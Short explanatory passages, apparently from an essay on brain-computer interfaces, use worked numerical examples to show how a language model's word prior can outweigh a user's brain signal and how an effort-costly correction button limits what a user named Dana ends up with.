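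For example, suppose the brain signal makes "sad" three times as likely as "glad", but the language model makes "glad" nine times as likely as "sad" in that sentence. Combining the two makes "glad" three times as likely as "sad", so the device produces "glad" even though the brain signal favored "sad". The user can delete the word, but that takes effort. Khajehnejad and colleagues add that users adapt their brain activity to the decoder's behavior.

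An implant that makes selecting easy also makes some remedies easy to use. Suppose Dana's has a "firmer" button that moves a letter up by 20 points, and pressing it takes 2 points of effort. She will press it whenever that brings the letter more than 2 points closer to her ideal. The mildest letter she could end up with then rises from 30 to 59. At 59, pressing the button would take the letter to 79, which is 9 points from her ideal instead of 11, so the improvement would only equal the effort.

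The button helps only if she wants to change the firmness and the AI carries out the request faithfully. For any other change, she needs another button or has to type.
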